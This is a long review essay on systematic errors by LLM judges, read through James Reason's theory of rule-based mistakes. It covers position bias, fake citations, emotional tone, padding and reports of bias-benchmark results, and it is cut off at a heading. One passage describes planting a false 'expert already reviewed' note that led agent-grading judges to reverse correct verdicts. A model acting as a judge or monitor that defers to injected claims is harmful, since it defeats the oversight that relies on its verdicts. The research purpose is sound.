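# Rule-based mistakes in LLM judges: misapplied rubrics and surface-triggered heuristics

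## Rule-based mistakes and how language models judge

An LLM judge is a large language model used to compare, score or check model outputs, usually those of a different model but sometimes its own. Developers use judges because human graders are slow and expensive, and because many outputs, such as essays, summaries and medical advice, have no answer key that a simple program could check them against. The judge receives a prompt containing the task, one or more answers and usually a rubric, which is the written criteria it should apply. It returns a verdict, with or without an explanation.

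Language models usually judge in one of three formats. In a pairwise comparison, the judge picks the better of two answers to the same question or declares a tie. In single-answer scoring, it gives one answer a number, say from 1 to 10. In item checking, someone first breaks the criteria into small questions, and the judge answers them one at a time. *RAID*, a system that detects intrusions into computer-controlled equipment and explains its alarms in plain language, includes a "Judge Agent" that works this way. It checked 1,040 statements from 26 explanations and marked 87% as exact matches to the condition they described, 9% as misinterpretations and 4% as matching no condition.

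The judging format limits which errors can occur. Answer order cannot affect a judge that sees only one answer, and general polish should influence a judge less when it decides a single yes-or-no item than when it scores the whole answer.

Benchmarks use judges to grade open-ended answers and to rank models. In training, the judge's verdict can serve as the reward, the number a model is trained to increase. In oversight, a judge reads what another model has done, such as the actions of a software agent, and flags whatever looks unsafe. Random errors mostly average out in a benchmark of thousands of questions, but errors that are always in the same direction stay in the final score. These consistent errors are worse in training, because the model learns to produce more of whatever the judge wrongly rewards.

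Many judges are now reasoning models, which are trained to write out intermediate reasoning before they answer. Such a judge can work through both answers before it gives a verdict. Whether this reduces errors depends a good deal on the kind of error.

Many of the mistakes language models make as judges follow regular patterns. Verdicts can shift with the order, length and tone of the answers, citations, a claim that most people agree, or similarity to the judge's own writing. A cue is a surface feature like these that can change a verdict without bearing on quality. Psychologists have long studied errors in which people respond to a familiar sign and miss what is different about the case. James Reason's account of these errors is the best known.

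### Three kinds of error

Reason, a British psychologist who died in 2025, became interested in error after he spooned cat food into a teapot in the early 1970s. Darby (2014), in *Error Messages*, recounts that he was making tea while his cat howled for food. He was struck by how orderly the blunder was. Two habitual routines had interfered with each other in a familiar kitchen while his attention was elsewhere. Reason went on to define an error as a planned sequence of actions or thoughts that misses its goal for some reason other than chance. An error is a slip (or a lapse, if memory fails) when the plan is right but the execution is faulty, and a mistake when the person does exactly what was planned but the plan was wrong.

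Reason wanted a finer division of mistakes and took it from Jens Rasmussen, a Danish engineer who studied the operators of industrial plants. Rasmussen's 1983 paper, *Skills, Rules, and Knowledge*, describes three levels of performance. At the skill-based level, people act without conscious control, as in handwriting or riding a bicycle. At the rule-based level, a person in a familiar situation follows a stored rule, which may come from experience, someone else's instructions or a recipe. At the knowledge-based level, the person has no stored rule and has to state the goal, think up plans and test them against a mental model of how the system works.

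*Performance levels and error types*, a chapter of Reason's 1990 book *Human Error*, links each level of performance to a type of error. Skill-based performance produces slips and lapses. A rule-based mistake comes from applying a familiar if-then rule that does not fit the case, or a rule that is itself faulty. A knowledge-based mistake arises when no ready rule exists and the person must work out the problem with incomplete knowledge.

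*The Nature and Varieties of Human Error*, a chapter of Reason's later book *The Human Contribution*, illustrates the difference with doctors' prescriptions. A physician who writes 5 milligrams instead of 0.5 has made a slip. One who uses the wrong formula to adjust an antibiotic dose for a patient with kidney trouble has made a rule-based mistake. A junior doctor who doesn't adjust the dose because they don't know that kidney disease requires it has made a knowledge-based mistake. The patient gets the wrong dose in all three cases, so the outcome alone does not show which type of error occurred.

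A wrong verdict can likewise be a slip, a rule-based mistake or a knowledge-based mistake. A judge makes a slip if its written reasoning finds answer B better but its last line names A. It makes a rule-based mistake if it gives the higher mark to an answer with references, because references usually accompany careful work, but these references are invented. A judge is prone to a knowledge-based mistake when it must grade an original proof in an obscure field, with no reference solution and nothing similar in its training data.

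Rule-based mistakes are common among skilled workers. In a study of aircraft maintenance incidents, Australia's transport safety investigator, the ATSB, found that most of the human errors were rule-based mistakes, many of them based on mistaken assumptions. Slips and lapses contributed to about a third of the incidents.

### How the wrong rule wins

Reason's stock example is a family doctor who sees a feverish child during a flu epidemic and fails to recognise meningitis. The doctor's rule is a good one, because fever during a flu epidemic usually means flu.

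The process starts with signs, which Rasmussen defines as pieces of information that trigger stored actions. They differ from symbols, which a person can use to reason about how something works. The fever matches the condition of the rule "if a patient has a fever in an epidemic, treat for flu." Other rules may also match, such as one for meningitis, and the matching rules then compete. The outcome depends largely on each rule's strength, which grows every time the rule works. Rasmussen calls this the survival of the fittest rule. A rule also has an advantage if it describes the present case more exactly, which should favour the meningitis rule, but that rule can only compete if the doctor notices its signs.

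Those signs are countersigns to the flu rule, meaning features of the case that show the usual rule does not apply. In the later book Reason calls them contra-indications. A doctor who misses them applies the flu rule by default, and the consultation seems routine. The flu rule is then a strong-but-wrong rule, one that is applied because it has usually worked but gives the wrong result in this case. The Josie King Foundation's *Types of Errors*, a guide to patient safety, describes such behaviour as fitting past practice but not current circumstances, and as very difficult to overcome in people who have had good experience with it.

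Part of the reason the doctor does not stop to think is that thinking takes effort. Johnson writes in *GEMS*, a set of lecture notes on Reason's model, that people would rather use a rule, even a wrong one, than make the effort to work at the knowledge level. Research on reasoning suggests that the doctor may also not notice a need to think. In the model that *When Type 2 Processing Misfires* describes, a problem can call up several intuitive answers at once, and people reflect when they notice that the answers conflict. If one intuition is much stronger than its rival, they notice no conflict and accept the stronger one after a cursory look. Telling people to think harder will therefore not help much if nothing prompts them to start.

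*Characterizing the behavioural correlates of error awareness* shows people substituting one rule for another. Participants learned two rules with a fixed priority, so the second applied only when the first did not, and no signal indicated which rule a trial required. Of the errors on trials that called for the first rule, 76% came from correctly applying the second. In these cases, participants followed a valid procedure but missed the fact that the first rule applied.

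Rasmussen's illustration comes from the 1979 partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, an American nuclear plant. An operator testified to Congress that he had read a high level on one gauge as a sign of too much coolant, because the emergency procedure gave it that meaning. The procedure covered accidents that the designers had foreseen, and they had not foreseen this one. A colleague described the crew trying to work out which procedure to follow when nobody had written one for this accident.

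Training can do for a language model what years in a clinic or a control room do for a person. If detailed, well-organised answers with citations mostly got better ratings in a model's training data, the model will have learned to associate those features with a favourable verdict, and the more regular the pattern, the stronger the association. A cited source that does not contain the claim would be a countersign, meaning a cue that the usual association does not hold in this case.

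Models that apply written criteria do make errors of this kind. *Assessing Eligibility for Anticancer Drug Health Insurance Reimbursement Using Large Language Models* tested whether models could use a guideline to decide if a patient's cancer drug qualified for payment, did not qualify, or could not be judged from the facts given. In some of the 235 wrong decisions, the model approved a case that explicitly failed a condition because it met others, which is a clear example of a missed countersign. But in most of the errors (196, or 83.4%), a fact was missing and the model filled it in with an assumption. This looks more like Reason's general observation that the mind falls back on a familiar response when something is left unspecified.

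### Good rules misapplied, and bad rules

A misapplied good rule is a rule that is sound in most cases but that someone uses in an exception. Reason's 1990 book lists seven causes of this mistake, and the University of New Mexico's *The “Science” of Human Error* reproduces the list for medical staff. Each cause has a plausible counterpart in LLM judging.

- First exceptions. The first time a reliable rule fails, nothing in a person's experience warns of it. A judge whose training data held only honest citations is in this position when it meets a fabricated one.
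- Countersigns and nonsigns. The evidence against a rule arrives mixed with signs that support it and with nonsigns, which are noise. One false step in a proof sits among twenty correct ones and some pleasant prose.
- Informational overload. There is more to take in than anyone can. In a long record of an agent's work, the line that should disqualify it is easy to pass over.
- Rule strength. A rule with many past successes can win on a poor match.
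- General rules. Ordinary cases are more frequent than exceptions, so the rule for ordinary cases gets more practice and ends up stronger.
- Redundancy. Some signs nearly always occur together, and experienced people learn to look at a few and skip the rest. If clear layout and correct working usually go together, layout can come to stand in for both.
- Rigidity. People keep to a method that has served them even when a better or simpler one is available.

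The reasons overlap. A general rule is strong because it is general, and overload matters mainly because it hides countersigns. Busse (2002), in *Cognitive Error Analysis in Accident and Incident Investigation in Safety-Critical Domains*, illustrates the problem with a helicopter crash that killed five people in England in 1996. The pilot had lost sight of the ground at night. The standby instrument contradicted the main one, probably because nobody had switched it on, and the helicopter's nose rose too slowly for the pilot to feel it. Busse could class the failure to recover as a first exception, since the pilot was out of practice at flying on instruments and had not met such a mismatch before. It fitted informational overload equally well, because a cabin door had come open at a critical moment. The scheme offers no test for choosing between them, so the seven reasons are safer to use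 as a list of conditions in which good rules go wrong than as categories for sorting errors.

A bad rule is faulty in itself, and Reason distinguishes two kinds. A rule has an encoding deficiency when its "if" part leaves out or misdescribes the features that matter. It has an action deficiency when its "then" part calls for an action that is plainly incorrect, clumsy or inadvisable. Reason's human example is an action deficiency. A technician who rewired a signal box shortly before the Clapham rail disaster had the habit of bending old wires back instead of removing them. A judge that favours whichever answer comes first would have an encoding deficiency, since position has nothing to do with quality. A judge that correctly recognises two answers as nearly equal and then always picks the longer one would have an action deficiency.

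In *When Agentic LLMs Trust Poisoned Tools*, models choosing between two clinical guidelines sometimes picked one because it had arrived first and sometimes treated invented citations as additional evidence. The first mistake seems to come from a bad rule, and the second from a good rule misapplied.

Removing a bad rule does no harm, but removing a good rule that misfires in exceptions may reduce accuracy in all the ordinary cases where it was helping. For a good rule, the better remedy is to make the exceptions easier to notice.

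Reason's later book adds a third form of rule-based mistake, the failure to apply a good rule. *Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?* (2025) gives examples from models asked to find errors in worked solutions. Some answered the original question instead of reviewing the solution. Two early reasoning models, o1-preview and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, tended to assume that a solution was correct without evaluating it thoroughly. The written instructions can also be at fault, so a judge can follow a rubric faithfully and still judge badly. According to *Violations and the Varieties of Rule-related Behaviour*, the next chapter of Reason's book, bad procedures accounted for nearly 70% of human performance problems in the nuclear industry.

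### What the scheme predicts

If judges' errors resemble rule-based mistakes, they should be predictable. Reason calls it a myth that errors occur unpredictably. The same situations keep producing the same errors in different people, and he calls these situations error traps. For example, after answering a string of questions whose answers are oak, croak, joke, cloak and smoke, most people will say "yolk" when asked for the white of an egg. Reason traces nearly all error to under-specification. When something needed for a correct response is missing, the mind defaults to whatever is frequent and familiar in that context. On this view, a judge with a vague instruction to choose "the better answer" should rely on cues more than a judge with exact criteria.

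Rule-based mistakes should also recur. A judge given the same pair of answers again, or a new pair with the same cue, should lean the same way in its verdict. Slips should come and go between repetitions, and knowledge-based mistakes, which Reason says take a wide variety of forms, should show no consistent pattern. An experimenter can distinguish these patterns by changing the cue while keeping the content the same, and by repeating identical prompts to see how much verdicts vary when nothing changes.

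Rule-based mistakes should also come with confidence, since they happen, in Reason's words, "when you think you know what you are doing". People tend to notice slips, such as putting cat food in a teapot, whereas a mistaken plan that goes smoothly gives no such signal. *Thinking is Bad* (Panko, 2008), a paper on spreadsheet errors, gives rough detection rates that fit this pattern: 85% to 99% for slips and lapses, 40% to 60% for wrong formulas, and close to zero for errors in the design of the whole spreadsheet model. A judge's firm tone or high stated certainty is therefore weak evidence about whether a cue has decided the verdict.

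Reason's account differs most from a plain list of biases in predicting where errors will occur. If a cue acts like a good rule, the judge should do well where the cue and quality agree, and its errors should cluster where they disagree. Calling a judge "biased towards long answers" does not convey this pattern. If the errors are spread evenly, or disappear when the same prompt is run again, the comparison with rule-based mistakes is a poor one.

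### Whether a model has rules at all

One objection to calling a language model's mistakes rule-based is that the model is a neural network, a very large collection of numerical weights, and nothing in it need correspond to an if-then rule. Human operators, as Rasmussen notes, can usually report the rules they follow. Even for people, though, Panko doubts that anyone can apply Rasmussen's categories reliably to a finished spreadsheet. The categories came from detailed observation of experienced professionals, and one normally has to hear people think aloud to tell whether they are applying a rule or using general knowledge. A verdict alone provides even less evidence than a spreadsheet. A reasoning model also produces written reasoning, but that text may leave out what influenced the verdict.

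The scheme is also disputed within the study of human error. Busse finds its categories general, ambiguous and partly loosely defined, and reports that Rasmussen's framework got the lowest ratings on all but one criterion in a 1992 comparison of methods for identifying human error.

The comparison with Reason interprets a model's behaviour and does not assert that the model stores explicit rules. Busse describes the safety researcher Erik Hollnagel's distinction between the phenotype of an error, which is what an observer can see, and its genotype, the mental mechanism that supposedly produces it. The statement that a judge acts as if it followed the rule "more citations, better answer" describes a phenotype, which very different mechanisms could produce.

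Such descriptions can be informative. *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (2026) described people's wrong answers to ARC puzzles as small computer programs. In these puzzles, the solver works out from a few examples how to transform a coloured grid. In 10.8% of the wrong attempts, the participant applied an incorrect transformation to the right part of the grid. In others, the participant correctly applied a rule that covered only some of the necessary steps. The study concluded that the errors were not idiosyncratic departures from the correct rule. It did not need to show that people's brains run programs to reach this conclusion. Still, it is easier to find a rule that fits an error afterwards than to predict which cases will go wrong, and Reason's scheme is worth borrowing only if it can make such predictions.

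Researchers have used the scheme in work on AI, but mostly to classify human errors. *OntoPret* (2025) uses it to help machines interpret human behaviour, so that a robot, for example, can tell an unintended slip from a deliberate violation. *A New Era in Human Factors Engineering* (2024) applies it to people who use large models and warns that hard-to-recognise errors in the models' output may increase users' rule-based and knowledge-based mistakes. Neither classifies the verdicts of an LLM judge. Other work may do so, but researchers who study LLM judges mostly name errors after the cue involved, such as position or length.

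Studies of models' own errors sometimes arrive at similar categories without drawing on Reason's work. *Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Across Languages* (2025) sorts a reasoning model's failures on competition mathematics into five kinds. In one example, a model sets up 3 × 7 correctly but gets 22, which Reason would call a slip. In another, a model uses the area formula to find a circle's circumference, much like the physician with the wrong dosing formula. Gemini 2.5 Pro, acting as an LLM judge, read each wrong solution and gave it a single label for its most critical mistake.

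## Testing whether a surface cue changes a verdict

A single wrong verdict does not show whether a cue caused it, so researchers first give a judge a question with two answers, one of which they have good reason to think is better, and record its choice. They then change one feature that does not affect quality and ask again. If the judge first picks the better answer but switches after the researchers add an invented reference to the worse one, the reference probably caused the switch, because nothing else in the prompt changed.

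*Justice or Prejudice?* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2024) turned this experiment into a benchmark, CALM, which covers twelve biases. It tests nine of them by changing one thing about a pairwise comparison. The experimenter can swap the two answers, pad one with redundant sentences, rewrite it in an emotional tone, add a fake citation or break its reasoning. The experimenter can also leave the answers alone and reveal which models wrote them, claim that most people prefer one, attach a social identity to its author, or mention that the author loves pasta. The remaining three biases concern the judge's own reasoning, its own answers, and answers it is told have been revised.

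CALM determines which answer is better in two ways. For math and science questions, GPT-4-Turbo wrote two answers that both reach the correct result, but made one less clear and coherent. The other questions come from preference datasets, which mark one answer as preferred and one as rejected. These labels are a weaker standard, because a rejected answer may be just as good.

An ideal judge would keep its verdict in most of the tests. It should switch only in the broken-reasoning test, which damages the answer that used to be better.

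### Separating the cue from chance

Language models usually generate text with some randomness, so a verdict can change even if the prompt does not. In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges*, Casu, Battiato and Cavallaro (2026) sent Claude Haiku 4.5 the same 438 comparisons twice and got a different verdict on 116 of them. An experimenter who had swapped the order of the answers between the two runs might have attributed all 116 changes to the swap.

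The remedy is to send the original prompt twice and the altered prompt once. Call the first verdict y, the verdict on the repetition y′ and the verdict with the cue ŷ. Over n comparisons:

- robustness rate: RR = (number of comparisons where ŷ = y) / n
- consistency rate: CR = (number of comparisons where y′ = y) / n
- excess: E = (1 − RR) − (1 − CR) = CR − RR

A judge might repeat 96% of its verdicts when rerun on the same inputs, but keep only 85% when a fake citation is added. With the citation, 15 verdicts in 100 change, but 4 would have changed anyway, so the excess is 11 per 100.

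The excess can understate a cue's effect, because with only two possible verdicts a random change can undo the cue's change. Let q be the share of verdicts the cue changes, r the share chance changes, and s the share both change. A verdict ends up different only if exactly one of the two changes it, so the share that differ is q + r − 2s. If chance changes verdicts as often on the altered prompts as on the repeated ones, subtracting r leaves E = q − 2s, which is never more than q. If the cue and chance also act independently, then s = qr and, since r = 1 − CR, E = q(2CR − 1). In the example, q would be 0.11 / 0.92, or about 12 per 100.

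Ye and colleagues reported robustness (the share of verdicts a judge kept after a cue was added) and consistency (the share it kept when nothing changed), but did not subtract one from the other. Doing so changes how some of their results look. GPT-4-Turbo kept 85.8% of its verdicts when told which models had written the answers, which does not suggest a bias because it kept 85.6% when nothing changed. When the prompt included a claim that a majority preferred one answer, it kept 63.8%, about 22 percentage points less than when nothing changed.

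Repeating a test controls for randomness, but not for the possibility that any edit to the prompt would have changed the verdict. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), rewording the judge's instructions without changing their meaning reversed the majority verdict in 5 of 20 cases. A careful experiment therefore also needs a control edit that should not affect the verdict. For this control, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, used a note saying that one of the assistants identifies as a software engineer. Notes that named a disadvantaged group changed hardly any more verdicts than this note did.

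### Which answer carries the cue

The experimenter has to add the cue to each answer in turn, because they do not know in advance whether the judge favours or penalises it. Adding a citation can cause a wrong verdict only when it is on the worse answer, if the judge favours citations, or on the better answer, if the judge penalises them.

CALM padded only the worse answer, and its examples of fake citations also put them in the worse answer. Lukassen and colleagues tested fake citations in the better answer as well. Without citations, their five LLM judges from 2026 picked the better answer a median of 67% of the time. The median rose to 89% when the worse answer had a fake citation and fell to 31% when the better one did. The judges avoided whichever answer had the citation, but testing only the worse answer would suggest that fake citations make judges more accurate.

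Tests also need to control for the order of the answers. CALM's published data always lists the better answer first, so a judge that prefers the first answer regardless of quality would look accurate on it. Lukassen and colleagues shuffled the pairs so that the better answer came first in half of them.

### When a changed verdict is a rule-based mistake

The excess counts every change, including changes from wrong to right. The criterion for a rule-based mistake is stricter. The judge must be right without the cue, wrong with it, and wrong again when the experimenter repeats the prompt with the cue. A judge that is right without the cue was able to make the comparison, and if it is wrong again on repetition, the error was probably not a slip.

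A persistent error isn't enough to show a rule-based mistake. A model that has a fact wrong, or lacks it and always makes the same guess, will be wrong in the same way every time. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) calls these self-consistent errors, and counts an error as one only if 15 random samples and the model's default answer all give the same wrong content. Mistakes from missing knowledge can therefore repeat every time the model answers a given question, even though they may well follow no pattern from one question to the next, as Reason's scheme suggests.

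*Judging Against the Reference* (2026) found that judges tended to follow their training when it contradicted the reference answer they were given to grade against. Nearly all of the loss in accuracy disappeared when the experimenters replaced the reference with one that matched what the judge had learned in training. The judges could evidently follow the grading procedure. Their errors came from the conflict over facts, so removing citations or shuffling answers would not have prevented them.

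Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded but Not Immune*, came close to applying the full criterion. Their judges decided whether a software agent had completed its task, and could run code, open files and query databases to check. Each judge assessed a task three times without a cue and three times with a false note. The note said that a domain expert had already reviewed the work and reached the opposite of the judge's own majority verdict. The main measure was the harmful flip rate, the share of correct majority verdicts that became wrong. The highest rate across four judges and five sets of tasks was 40%.

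The experiment also shows why the test has to start from verdicts the judge gets right without the cue. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge, the note turned 18% of correct verdicts into wrong ones and 30% of wrong verdicts into correct ones, so a count of all changes would have mixed the two effects.

In 67% to 75% of the harmful flips by the two Claude judges, the judge investigated much as before, wrote down the correct conclusion and then reversed it to agree with the note. (Three language models classified the flips by comparing the records, so this result also relies on LLM judges.) The judge clearly knew enough to decide correctly, and the pattern fits a rule such as "defer to the expert" better than a slip. A slip could also produce a verdict that contradicts the judge's own reasoning, but slips would not be expected to repeatedly move verdicts toward the note.

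Taking the majority of three verdicts reduces the role of chance but doesn't remove it. On a hard case where a judge is right 60% of the time, the majority of three will be wrong about 35% of the time even without a cue. A second set of three verdicts without the note would show how many of the flips are due to chance.

### LLM judges of 2024 and 2026

Lukassen and colleagues report the most detailed results on how current judges respond to CALM's cues. They tested two LLM judges from CALM's 2024 line-up, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, and five from 2026: Claude Haiku 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Qwen3.8-27B, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash. They also tested eight typed decision models, which return a probability for each allowed answer without writing any text. Most typed decision models are language models trained further for this purpose. The median one costs about a thirty-seventh as much per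 judgment as the median 2026 LLM judge.

Each judge received 972 original prompts twice and 13,251 altered prompts once. The prompts covered twelve tests: the nine from CALM, citations on the better answer, padding on the better answer, and the neutral note. Every judge was instructed to ignore the order and length of the answers and the names of the assistants.

The study counts a result as a bias only when the whole 95% confidence interval of the excess lies above 5 per 100. Statistical significance alone would be too weak a criterion, because even a handful of changed verdicts is significant for a judge that almost always gives the same verdict when asked again. Of 88 combinations of a typed decision model and a test, 81 showed a significant excess, but only 43 passed the threshold. The choice of threshold is a judgment call, and it affects the count. The median 2026 LLM judge has a bias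 in six of the twelve tests at a threshold of 2, in four at 5, and in three at 10.

The table gives the excess per 100 verdicts. For groups of judges, it gives the range, with the number of biased judges in brackets. For broken reasoning, it gives the number of flaws per 100 that the judge overlooked beyond chance.

| Cue | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4o | Five LLM judges of 2026 | Eight typed decision models |
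|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional tone, on either answer | 17 | 30 | 29 to 38 (5) | 24 to 39 (8) |
| Citation on the better answer | 7 | 14 | 26 to 35 (5) | 8 to 38 (7) |
| Citation on the worse answer | 13 | 12 | 9 to 32 (3) | 8 to 18 (7) |
| Padding on the better answer | 7 | 4 | 10 to 19 (5) | 2 to 14 (3) |
| Padding on the worse answer | 16 | 2 | 0 to 3 (0) | 0 to 10 (1) |
| Answers swapped | 37 | 21 | 1 to 6 (0) | 8 to 24 (8) |
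| Claimed majority for the worse answer | 15 | 3 | 1 to 6 (0) | 3 to 27 (5) |
| Famous model's name on the worse answer | 10 | 6 | 1 to 6 (0) | 2 to 21 (3) |
| Broken reasoning | 35 | 1 | 2 to 10 (1) | 1 to 12 (1) |
| Irrelevant detail | 4 | 5 | 1 to 7 (1) | 1 to 6 (0) |
| Social identity | 4 | 3 | 0 to 2 (0) | 2 to 9 (1) |
| Neutral note | 4 | 4 | −1 to 2 (0) | 2 to 5 (0) |

LLM judges have improved most on position bias. Swapping the answers changed 37 verdicts per 100 beyond chance for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 21 for GPT-4o, but at most 6 for any 2026 LLM judge. A modest bias is still possible, since the confidence intervals for Qwen3.8-27B and Claude Haiku 5.5 run from 2 to about 10.

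Judges' reactions to tone and citations have not weakened. Giving the better answer an emotional tone lowered the median accuracy of the 2026 judges from 97% to 30%. A fake citation still makes GPT-3.5 Turbo more likely to choose an answer, but it makes GPT-4o and all five newer judges less likely to do so. Casu and colleagues ran CALM on six other judges and found effects in the same direction. Tone and fake citations were the two cues those judges handled worst, and when a verdict changed, it moved away from the emotional answer in 97% of cases and from the cited one in 89%.

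The typed decision models show that a judge's resistance to a surface cue can be lost. All eight have a position bias. Perplexity Decider and Clef are both versions of Qwen3.8-27B, but a claim about what the majority chose changed 26 and 27 of their verdicts per 100 beyond chance, compared with 6 for Qwen itself. The cause could be the extra training or the lack of a written explanation, and the experiment could not separate the two. Decision models and LLM judges still tend to fail on the same prompts. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) also found that LLM judges repeated 96% of one decision model's most confident errors.

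The probabilities these models return also show how confident they were before the cue was added. Most cues mainly affected close calls, reversing 30% of the verdicts given with a probability below 0.6 but only 3% of those given with more than 0.9. Reason's account of under-specification would predict this, because close calls leave the most room for habit. Tone and citations on the better answer were exceptions, reversing about half and 14%, respectively, of the verdicts given with more than 0.9. Overturning a confident, correct verdict looks much more like the effect of a strong-but-wrong rule.

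### The reversal on padding

GPT-3.5 Turbo treated length as a sign of quality. Padding the worse answer cut its accuracy from 86% to 72%, and padding the better answer raised it to 95%. Padding barely changed GPT-4o's accuracy. The effect was reversed in the 2026 judges, whose median accuracy fell from 97% to 85% when the better answer was padded and barely changed when the worse answer was padded. With CALM's original placement, which pads the worse answer, Lukassen and colleagues would have found an excess of at most 3 and could have concluded that padding no longer affected these judges.

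In Reason's terms, one rule seems to have replaced another. "The longer answer is better" works when the extra length adds substance, but not when it only adds repetition. The newer judges behave as if they had turned that exception into a rule of its own, "mark down the padded answer". This is also a good rule, since padding seldom helps a reader, but it misfires when the padded answer is still better because its rival is more confused. The padded answer's clearer explanation is then the countersign, the evidence that the rule does not apply, and the judge gives it too little weight.

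Some of the 10 to 19 verdict changes per 100 may be justified. Both answers in these pairs are correct and differ mainly in clarity. Redundant sentences make an answer somewhat worse, so padding the better one narrows the gap and may sometimes close it. We would need human verdicts on the padded pairs to know how many of the changes are mistakes.

### Mistakes or reasonable doubts

The results on tone have the same problem. GPT-4-Turbo wrote the emotional versions, and the only checks on them are those reported in the CALM paper. One angry rewrite of a simple sum opens with a question about whether the reader really needs it spelled out. A judge instructed to consider helpfulness could reasonably mark that down even if it had no bias against anger itself. Some rewrites changed the verdict of almost every LLM judge and others changed the verdict of almost none, as one would expect if some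 of them had damaged more than the tone.

The citations were all invented, and some were absurd. In one, Nelson Mandela explains in 1994 that the last step of the process is the bird leaving its nest. A judge that rates an answer lower because of such a citation is responding to a countersign that GPT-3.5 Turbo, which still favours fake citations, seems to miss. That judge may still overcorrect by rejecting an answer that remains better than its rival. Only a test with genuine citations could show whether the newer judges react to signs of fabrication or to any citation.

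GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash ran at low reasoning effort and the other LLM judges ran with reasoning switched off, so the figures may not hold for judges that reason at length. The study also sent each altered prompt only once, so it cannot show which individual errors would have recurred. It shows that a cue changes verdicts across many prompts, but it does not test the last part of the criterion for a rule-based mistake.

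## The order in which answers are shown

Position bias is a tendency to favour an answer because of its place in the prompt. It is easy to test for by swapping two answers, which changes their order but not their wording. A judge that picks the first answer both before and after the swap has chosen a different answer each time.

Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, documented position bias in three early judges. They had GPT-3.5 answer each of 80 questions twice to produce pairs of similar answers, then showed the judges every pair in both orders. GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders for 65% of the pairs, GPT-3.5 for 46% and Claude-v1 for 24%. Claude-v1 favoured whichever answer came first in 75% of the pairs and whichever came second in none, although the prompt told the judges to avoid position bias. When two answers about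 business etiquette in Japan were swapped, GPT-4 reversed its verdict and justified it each time by describing the first answer as more detailed.

Such reversals could determine which model ranked higher. *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) found that, with ChatGPT as the judge, choosing which answer came first was enough to make Vicuna-13B, a small open model, beat ChatGPT on 66 of 80 questions. The bias has shrunk in leading judges since 2024, but many judges still have it.

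### Where the preference comes from

Zheng and colleagues suspected that position bias comes from the training data or the left-to-right design of language models. The design is easier to study. A model reads a prompt as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Through a mechanism called attention, it processes each token using information from other tokens, but in nearly all current models only from earlier ones. The model can therefore use the first answer when it processes the second, but not the other way round.

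Early tokens also have more chances to influence the rest because more later tokens draw on them, as *On the Runway Cascade of Transformers for Language Modeling* (2026) explains. In the mathematical model of *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025), this advantage grows in the deeper layers. Position encoding, which marks where each token stands, partly offsets it. The most popular kind tends to weaken attention between distant tokens, which favours the answer closest to where the judge writes its verdict. Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, found that these competing effects often give the start and end of a text more influence than the middle. This doesn't show which answer benefits when there are only two.

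Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Eliminating Position Bias of Language Models*, argued that left-to-right attention and position encoding are the only parts of a standard model that make a text's position matter. They changed both so that the two answers could attend to each other and the model's attention scores determined their order. They proved that the order of the answers in the prompt then cannot affect the output. Accuracy in judging pairs of answers to reasoning problems rose by 8 to 10 percentage points, so order had been causing errors.

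This explains how order can affect a verdict, but not why one judge favours the first answer and another the second. Nearly all models share both components, so the direction probably depends a good deal on training. In *BayesJudge* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 gave 908 order-dependent verdicts on news summaries and chose the second summary in 794 of them. DeepSeek-V4-Flash gave only 142, much more evenly split. GPT-4o-mini also favoured the second summary, but in *The Coin Flip Judge?* it chose the first answer in most of its verdicts on 21 of 29 questions.

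Some apparent position bias may be a preference for a label. In multiple-choice tests, models assign some option letters a higher probability whatever the options contain, and *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors* (2023) found that this explained more of their bias than position did. A judge that answers "A" or "B" makes a similar choice, and simply swapping the answers cannot separate the two causes, because whichever answer comes first is labelled "A". When Zheng and colleagues renamed the assistants, the share of pairs in which Claude-v1 favoured the first answer fell from 75% to 11%, and the share in which it favoured the second rose from 0% to 29%. It had apparently been favouring the name "Assistant A". Renaming made almost no difference to GPT-4.

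### Close answers and clear winners

Shi, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Judging the Judges*, tested 15 judges on 22 tasks, with answers from about 40 models and over 150,000 evaluations in all. They used three metrics:

- Repetition stability is the share of repetitions of an identical prompt that give the most frequent verdict, averaged over prompts.
- Position consistency is the share of pairs for which the judge names the same winner, or a tie, in both orders.
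- Preference fairness gives the direction of the bias. For two answers, the published formula simplifies to (r − p) / n, where r is the number of pairs in which the judge leans towards the second position, p the number in which it leans towards the first, and n the number of all pairs. A score of 0 means no net lean, 1 means always the second position and −1 always the first.

Claude-3-Haiku's results on software-development tasks show how the metrics complement each other. Its stability was 0.90, its consistency 0.23 and its fairness score 0.75. So out of 100 pairs, it judged the two answers the same way in both orders in only 23. It favoured the second position in about 76, whichever answer was there, and the first in about 1.

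The most capable judges had a stability above 0.95, so randomness cannot explain most of their reversals. The bias of a single judge could also change direction between question sets. Gemini-1.0-pro scored 0.30 on general questions and −0.05 on software development. Judges could declare a tie only in the software development set, which may account for some of the change.

Shi and colleagues found that judges are most consistent when one answer is clearly better and least consistent when the two are close. The length of the answers hardly mattered. However, some of the relationship between consistency and the quality gap follows from how they calculated the gap, which they inferred from the judges' own verdicts. They took the share of comparisons that a model won, counting each tie or reversal as half a win, and measured how far that share was from one half. With W consistent wins and L consistent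 losses in n pairs, the gap is |W − L| / 2n. Reversed pairs add to neither W nor L, so the gap can never be more than half the position consistency. A judge with a consistency of 0.23 could not show a gap above 0.115, however different the answers were.

Zheng and colleagues have evidence without this problem. When GPT-4 compared answers from GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1, another capable assistant, swapping the order of the answers reversed its verdict on almost a third of the pairs. When it compared GPT-3.5 with LLaMA-13B, which had not been trained as an assistant, 98.8% of its verdicts stayed the same after the swap.

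### Repeatable but biased

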